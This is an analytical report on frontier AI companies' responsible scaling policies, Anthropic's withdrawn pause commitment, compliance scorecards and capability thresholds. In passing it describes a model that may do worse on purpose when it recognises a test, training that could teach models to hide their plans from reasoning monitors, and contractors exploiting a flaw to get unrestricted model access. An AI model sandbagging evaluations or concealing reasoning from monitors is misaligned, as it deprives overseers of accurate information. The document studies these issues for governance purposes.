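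Karnofsky attributes most of the success at Level 3 to everyone at Anthropic knowing that the goal was public and had its leaders' support. If that is right, the roadmap should work nearly as well as the old rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that a list of aspirations will create the same fear of looking bad. The experience with Level 3 cannot settle this, because the public goal and the threat of a blocked launch were both present. Karnofsky also calls it an open question. He is more certain that neither version could keep risk low by voluntary means, and agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

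### The dispute over broken trust

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its promise, but he still holds that it broke a promise people had relied on. The first version of the policy included the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". When a critic complained online that the company had not made clear when it would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to this passage, called the conditions "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

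Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Habryka, employees also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky now considers pausing for that reason unreasonable.

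Anthropic's defenders reply that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Hubinger says he was explaining where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky adds he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable.

Anthropic's right to revise the policy is a weak defence against this complaint. Readers could expect Anthropic to change its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but a promise to stop is worth little if the company can remove it when stopping becomes expensive. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, concedes that much of the first version's text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He says this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and that he was among those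 at fault.

It is harder to establish how much Anthropic gained from the impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the company and its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter rules. Thomas accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation. He understood the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that legislators could adopt them. Apart from Hubinger's comment and the policy itself, most of the evidence is people's memories of private conversations.

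The timing is awkward for Anthropic. Thomas recalls that staff could follow discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it in February. In March and May 2025, Anthropic published two more versions that kept the old commitment. This does not prove bad faith, since the company had not yet decided, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. But someone reading the policy in May 2025 could not have known that Karnofsky, who was working on it full-time, wanted to remove its best-known promise.

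The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he thinks the company should stop scaling for other reasons. He wants it held accountable for making the promise. He and Mowshowitz now refuse to call anything in the policy a commitment and instead say that Anthropic "intends" to do it. This loss of trust affects competition as well as Anthropic's reputation. Companies that would pause if they trusted each other need promises they can believe, and Anthropic, which had done the most to promote such promises, has made its own less believable.

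### Why GovAI's authors changed their minds

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first reacted rather negatively. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps a government response. They expected much less attention if a Risk Report admitted to unacceptable risk and then justified the release. Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that without a clear trigger, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

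GovAI's view became more favourable as it studied the details. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. Anthropic was not lowering any safeguard already in place. Its Risk Reports would cover some models in internal use, which can be dangerous before customers can use them, and would explain why the company had decided to go ahead. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way.

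They also thought that dropping the promise openly and publishing more information was better than the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but this would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

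The comparison fairly describes Anthropic's options in 2026, but it makes the new version look better than it should on one point. Anthropic can still argue in a Risk Report that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, so the same temptation remains. The new requirements make this argument easier for outsiders to criticise, but they do not stop the company from relying on it.

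GovAI's approval also had conditions. It wanted Anthropic to make more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. These would be far less of a burden than a pause. GovAI also said that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should campaign for regulation harder than it had.

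### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps three commitments from February that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
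|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or will very soon, and no competitor is close to one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
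| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether Anthropic was in the lead in this sense, because public tests compare released models, and a competitor's most advanced model may still be in training or in internal use. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, and Karnofsky says the company would find it very hard to know its competitors' capabilities. So it could be ahead and still honestly conclude that it lacked this evidence. The commitment also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a delay shrinks that lead. If the company was three months ahead and needed a year to make its models safe, the commitment would lapse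 with at least nine months of work left.

The second situation is easier to observe if companies publish their safety arguments, because outsiders can then judge whether those arguments are strong. But every relevant competitor has to qualify, so a single careless one would release Anthropic from the commitment. Outsiders would also have to guess which companies Anthropic considers close to a highly capable model.

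A better safeguard at another company is the easiest of these to spot, because companies often announce such measures and customers may notice them. Judging whether Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost requires private information about Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could also make a significant effort and fail without breaking its commitment.

Anthropic has not promised to announce which situation it believes it is in. It must compare itself with its competitors in a Risk Report only if it cites them to justify a risk. Karnofsky sees these commitments as a way to signal intentions, and believes both their benefits and drawbacks are "pretty low".

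The commitments also do not cover the case where the pressure is likely to be greatest. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are about to reach the automated research threshold at the same time, and the rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic is not in the lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so it has made no promise to delay. This is close to the situation Wasil described in 2023. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover.

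### Later revisions and other companies

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic stated in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which it described as already true of version 3.0. The next three revisions, up to July, changed capability thresholds and the rules for Risk Reports and outside review, but did not restore the promise to pause.

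Critics feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's withdrawal but not its new reports. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's withdrawal may have made this easier, but it cannot have started the trend. By the end of 2025 all three already had policies that depended partly on what their rivals did, and Anthropic had broadened its escape clause more than a year before it dropped its pause commitment.

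### A correction or a retreat

Karnofsky presents the change as a correction of design flaws, and some of those flaws were real. Anthropic had promised safeguards it had not defined, on a schedule that depended on how fast its models improved. It had also expected its tests to give clearer results than they did. A company with no competitors would have run into both problems.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment, though, is hard to explain without competition. A developer is strongly tempted to deny that its model has reached a threshold because a pause would let rivals overtake it. Unfinished safeguards would be a reason to wait if waiting did not put the developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic could have fixed the vague requirements and kept a promise to pause for a limited time, or at least promised to stop if it failed to maintain its Level 3 safeguards. Instead, as GovAI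 notes, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

The episode therefore supports the substance of Wasil's prediction, although he expected a company to violate its policy and Anthropic revised its policy first. It does not support the stronger claim that these policies achieve nothing. Anthropic kept the Level 3 safeguards in the rewrite, though these were the part it had already found manageable.

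Dropping the promise also did not mean that Anthropic would never slow down. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November, which no commitment required, hardly meets that test, since Karnofsky thought Level 4 might take years. But it does suggest that in February Anthropic could have promised a short pause and kept its word.

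## How well companies have kept their safety promises

Anthropic never had to act on its promise to pause, which it has since withdrawn. Most promises by AI companies are more routine, such as testing their models on schedule, publishing the results, filtering dangerous requests and guarding the weights. Many of these promises have already come due, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies did.

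Stelling and colleagues found the twelve published policies so imprecise that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54% on the researchers' scale, three times the current median.

### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed study of how well companies have kept their promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights, and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. The commitments contained no capability thresholds and no promise to pause.

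Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

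The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is high partly because companies that make no images or audio mostly got full marks automatically, but the eight that do make them still averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

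This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies keep the promises that help sell their products and neglect those whose benefits customers never see. But a low score is not proof of neglect. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and it has a legitimate reason to keep its defences secret. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

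The study also can't show that any company acted because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed. Anthropic (2026) now has a web page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Companies disclose more through such pages, but readers still have to take the company's word for what it did.

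### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent and covers responsible scaling policies directly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute collected up to 3 June. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

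| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four dropped at least one grade and only Meta improved. Small changes mean little, because the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. The gap between the top three and the rest is more informative because it is larger, but it partly reflects openness. All of the top three answered the institute's survey, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

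The index covers both what companies do and what they write. Its grades for safety frameworks assess written policies, so a company could score well with an excellent policy that it ignored. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

A company can also rank high after breaking a promise. Anthropic came first even though the Future of Life Institute urged it to restore the pause commitment it had withdrawn. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release new systems even if this is "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes beyond the evidence, which shows that the companies have given themselves more freedom to release a dangerous model, but not that they plan to use it.

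### Late tests and missing documents

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days past their three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tests for autonomy without updating the policy that listed them, and in one area it had not designed its tests around the promised safety buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal.

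A three-day delay hardly matters. The weak elicitation is more serious, because it could hide that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps more systematically. For the other three problems, it changed the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Its argument for the longer interval was reasonable, because rushing makes tests worse. But a company that finds its own violations and also rewrites the rules can always end up in compliance.

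Other companies published safety documents late. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but the public could already use the model. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published one in August.

Some companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still published no policy by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that they included all three Chinese signatories. Writing a policy costs an AI company very little, so expense alone doesn't explain why companies break their promises. Some break even inexpensive ones if nobody important to them is paying attention.

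### The safeguards of May 2025

The best example of a company keeping a demanding promise is Anthropic's introduction of its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. The company had them ready when it released the first model they applied to. It also published a report on its approach to the filters and security controls.

Karnofsky credits the policy with the filters and says that the published report also had a lasting effect. When employees considered weakening a filter or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky has an interest in showing that the policy worked, but he is unsure that the filters were worth all the effort Anthropic put into them.

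Anthropic's record on security is less impressive, because the company made its standard easier shortly before meeting it. The standard originally excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Karnofsky defends the lower standard by arguing that stopping skilled employees with authorised access to the weights was unrealistic in the time available. He adds that Anthropic would probably have met that standard even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The standard was undemanding, but working to meet it led Anthropic to build a useful safeguard that the final wording may not have required.

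### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that its biological weapons filters had never covered the contractors who talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

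The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the filters and the logging of anything they would have flagged, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that the filters were supposed to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

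After finding the error, Anthropic had another of its models search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to try to elicit dangerous answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62.

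Anthropic also argues that someone would need many exchanges over several weeks to get serious help with a weapon. This makes a few stray answers less worrying, but it does little to reduce concern about people with regular access, because contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and most could hold open-ended conversations. The reassurance therefore depends mainly on the search, which covered only the transcripts Anthropic had kept and relied on a model to recognise disguised requests.

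Anthropic had announced a safeguard, believed it was in place and failed to check. Competition does not explain this failure, since nobody at the company seems to have decided that the filters were too expensive for contractors. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published its first Risk Report and a new policy that kept the Level 3 safeguards regardless of what competitors did. In August it conceded that its February assessment had been too favourable.

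The gap also shows how little a scorecard based on public documents can reveal. The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June, and its reviewers assessed Anthropic's filters without knowing that tens of thousands of people had bypassed them. Anthropic's own staff could not have told them this before April.

The same Risk Report disclosed other errors. AI companies often monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in case it is planning something harmful. If the process that grades the answers also has access to this reasoning, training may teach the model to hide its plans. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic made this mistake in training several models, including in 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. The company had believed that it had fixed almost every source of the problem, but then found more.

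Mowshowitz nevertheless thought slightly better of Anthropic afterward, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to disclose them all. Comparisons between companies have to allow for disclosure, since a company that searches for its own failures and publishes them will look worse than one that does neither. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google knows whether those companies have had similar gaps in their filters.

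### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

A company gives up more by holding back a finished model than by publishing a document, so holding one back is better evidence that it takes safety seriously. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that it planned to let anyone download, saying it needed more time for safety tests. It released the model the following month. The delay was short, but the reason was sound, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

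In 2026, Anthropic withheld general release of its Mythos system until it had safeguards ready, according to ai.rud.is. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of them, in almost every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published the evidence and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software. The public version, Fable 5, is the same model as Mythos 5, which remained available by invitation only, but with broader filters.

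A small number of contractors got around the restriction by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key to Mythos Preview, which let them use it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. The US government was less satisfied with the new safeguards than Anthropic was, and within days of Fable 5's release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. The suspension shows that a company and a government can disagree about when a model is ready, but it isn't evidence of voluntary restraint.

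Anthropic plans to keep a third model, known only as Model 2, for internal use. It describes the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too dangerous to release, that Anthropic may not want to speed up its competitors, or that the model could simply be specialised for internal work. Without a stated reason, the decision does not count as a safety measure, and it doesn't remove the risks of internal use either.

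### Whether the policies made the difference

A company may do what its policy requires for reasons unrelated to the policy. It might fear lawsuits, or its leaders might have taken the same precautions anyway. The best evidence that a policy changed a company's conduct would be an expensive measure that the policy required, that some people in the company resisted, and that similar companies without a policy did not take.

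The misuse filters come closest to showing that policies work. The policy required them, they inconvenienced customers, and according to Karnofsky they competed with other work inside the company. But the evidence lacks a comparison with a company that had no policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues list as tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, but both had policies too. The policies could explain these steps, but it could also be that any large company would add protections once its tests suggested that its product might help terrorists.

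The contrast between xAI and the leading companies suggests, but does not show, that a strong policy improves a company's behavior. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. But reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, so xAI differs from the leaders in much more than its policy. A company that cares about safety is more likely both to write a strong policy and to behave well, and nine companies are too few to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of caring about safety.

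The restriction of Mythos suggests that companies take some precautions for reasons other than their policies. It was probably the most expensive precaution Anthropic had taken by then, yet Anthropic's policy did not require it. Cyberattacks are not among the core threats that Anthropic assesses under that policy, an omission that Mowshowitz calls odd. OpenAI's policy does have thresholds for cyberattacks, and OpenAI applied them to Astra, so two companies with different rules took precautions against a similar danger. Anthropic's training delay in November was not required by any commitment either.

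Mowshowitz offers a plausible view of responsible scaling policies, which he takes seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

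If he is right, the public is relying more on the judgement of a few executives than on written rules. That has worked fairly well for dangers that were easy to demonstrate, such as a model that breaks into software, but it gives much less protection when the evidence is ambiguous or the executives stand to lose a lot by stopping. Written promises were supposed to help in those cases, but so far companies have either not faced such cases or have changed the promise first.

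### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have regulated themselves for much longer. The American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but in its early years the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

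In 2000, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a comparison of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law required from plants, whether or not their owners had joined. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership increased a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

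The same two economists found that members had fewer accidents. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI companies have similarly mixed incentives. Embarrassing chatbot behavior hurts sales, so companies have their own reasons to prevent it. A catastrophe would harm mostly people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders, so the chemical industry's record on pollution is the more relevant precedent for that risk.

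Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, grade each plant. The institute shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities, and a poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that title, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

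| | Responsible Care in its early years | US nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No required outside inspection | Regular visits by teams that include staff from other plants | Outside evaluators at some companies, by agreement |
| Penalty for poor results | Little beyond pressure from other members | Pressure from other utilities, higher insurance costs, and a regulator that can close the plant | Mainly embarrassment, plus modest fines in some places |
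| Competition | Strong | Weak, since most utilities had local monopolies | Very strong |
| Independent measure of results | Emissions that plants had to report by law | Incidents that plants have to report by law | No good measure of catastrophic risk |

Even in nuclear power, peer pressure was not always enough. The institute's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner took the problems seriously only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987. The commission had found that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. After the closure, the institute pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left.

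AI companies would also find it harder to inspect each other. A utility in Pennsylvania lost nothing when engineers from Illinois learned how it ran its reactor, because the two did not compete for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do compete, so OpenAI could hardly let Anthropic's staff examine its unreleased models. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they cannot raise a company's insurance costs or shut it down.

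## Whether capability thresholds are clear enough to act on

Outside evaluators can check whether a company followed its policy only if they can tell when the policy called for action. That depends on the capability thresholds. A usable threshold meets four requirements:

- It tracks the danger, so that a model above the line really is riskier than one below it.
- Someone can test whether a model has crossed it.
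- Outsiders can compare it with other companies' thresholds.
- It stays fixed while the company applies it.

It is hard to write a capability threshold that both tracks the danger and can be tested. A company could set the threshold at a score of 60% on a published quiz about viruses. Anyone could check the score, but a model might pass the quiz and still be little help to a terrorist. The company could instead set the threshold at significant help with a weapon. That describes the danger well, but no test measures it directly. The leading companies have mostly chosen wording of this second kind and left the choice of tests to their staff.

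A proposed threshold for cyberattack capability comes closer to doing both. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which tries to derive common minimum thresholds for the industry, bases it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. No model released before 2026 completed all 32. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Under the proposal, a model crosses the threshold when its success rate is distinguishable from zero on a fixed computing budget. The budget has to be fixed because models improved by up to 59% when testers let them process ten times as much text.

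Even this trigger needs more work, because one lucky run could set it off. The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero to prevent this, but with the type of interval it uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero.

A threshold can change how a company decides to restrict a model, as the same two models show. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under its policy, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks and restricted the model on its own judgement.

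### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best case for comparing the policies, since all three leading companies have a threshold for them. The table gives the lower threshold in each policy, with a note on any higher one.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background | Novices | Actors with low to medium resources |
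| What they could do with it | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| How much help | "Significantly" helps | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to cause that harm |
| Higher threshold | Replaces scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without people | None |
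| A verdict from 2025 | Claude Opus 4 provisionally over the line (May) | GPT-5 treated as over the line (August) | Gemini 3 Pro below the line (November) |

The lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, so a common minimum is possible in principle. But similar wording does not ensure similar decisions. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its threshold in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguards meant for models above its own threshold. An outsider cannot tell from this whether Gemini was less dangerous than Claude Opus 4.5 or Google DeepMind's threshold was higher.

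Part of the difficulty is that the companies define the amount of help differently. Suppose that an attack requires good planning followed by difficult laboratory work, and that a novice has a 30% chance of planning well and then a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work. The novice's overall chance is 0.3%. A model that guarantees good planning more than triples that chance, but only to 1%. This could well count as significant help under Anthropic's threshold. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's also depends on how many people would attempt the attack and how many others they would kill.

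*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds no existing biological test that can work as a trigger. Such a test must be one on which models are not already near the top score, must have been validated by other organisations, and must cover the whole path from planning an attack to releasing the agent. Models already score near the maximum on long-form questions about planning. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but the test covers only part of the path.

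Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to measuring the danger, but nobody else can repeat them. Participants scored 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. A model that recognises a test may also do worse on purpose.

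Policies across the industry have more basic gaps. METR found that, of twelve policies, nine specify how often the company must test its models and nine set conditions for halting a release. All twelve describe some way of holding the company accountable, but three contain no capability threshold.

### How Anthropic's automated research threshold changed

A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to define than one for weapons, because the danger is how quickly other capabilities might follow. Anthropic added such a threshold in October 2024 and has since changed its definition four times.

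| Date | Definition |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (version 2.1) | Lower level: fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| February 2026 (version 3.0) | Compresses two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 (version 3.1) | Doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
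| July 2026 (version 3.4) | Must also double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help |

In the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, effective scaling means growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the lower level and redefined the higher one. Readers then pointed out that the new wording could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the progress they make. Anthropic chose progress, which is the more demanding standard because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce results twice as fast.

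Under the July definition, which was still in force in November, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that either of two things is true:

1. Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has undergone "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

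The second route has two conditions, and both must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

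Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

The July addition matters most if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without AI's help. The April wording would arguably cover this case, because AI has doubled the rate from 5 to 10, but the July wording does not, because it would require a rate of 20. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress in this example might continue at a steady pace. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

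OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define the danger in another way. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to deliver a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. Google DeepMind refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but gives no number.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are closer than they look. A year at double speed produces 24 months of normal progress, 12 more than usual. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, also 12 more than usual. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore proposes five times the normal rate for at least three months as a minimum that all three companies could accept.

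The paper applies this rule to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's best score on the index rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast. That is well below the rule's fivefold threshold, and the paper concludes that Mythos Preview did not meet it. But Anthropic's April definition requires only a twofold speedup, which the same figures could satisfy if the pace lasted a year. It would still be necessary to determine whether automated research was the cause. A common minimum makes companies easier to compare, but in this case it would have been less cautious than Anthropic's existing policy.

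### Whether the lines move as models approach them

Critics suspect that companies redraw their thresholds when a model is about to cross them, and the timing of Anthropic's changes gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, as it had already noted for its previous model. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. On 8 July it added the extra condition for automated research, and its next Risk Report assessed its models as they stood a week later.

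Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, enabling a well-funded team to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. As Constantin reports, Anthropic said in August that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Its models might therefore have crossed the old threshold, in which case Anthropic's policy would have called for it to extend its filters to more kinds of biological work.

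Anthropic replies that the early wordings did not match the risks it was worried about. It said in April that, under a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. A threshold that most recent models have crossed cannot distinguish the ones that need stronger safeguards. The May revision also made the threshold stricter in one respect, because it now covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old version required far greater damage.

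The reply is less convincing for the entry-level researcher threshold. In February Anthropic had complained that the threshold was hard to test, which is different from saying that a model above it would be safe. The rewritten policy added a separate threshold for misaligned models, based on how heavily people rely on a model and what it can access. This is probably a better guide to the danger of sabotage than a comparison with a junior employee, but the duty attached to it is weaker. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, whereas it now promises to describe the risks and its monitoring in its Risk Reports.

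The direction of the changes is also suspicious, because both made the automated research threshold harder to meet. The April clarification adopted the more demanding reading, and the July revision added a condition. If Anthropic were only correcting mistakes, some corrections should have made the threshold easier to meet.

Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the July version of the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). This is strong evidence against the charge that the company rewrote the definition to avoid that finding, because a company with only that motive would have been unlikely to announce the finding four months later.

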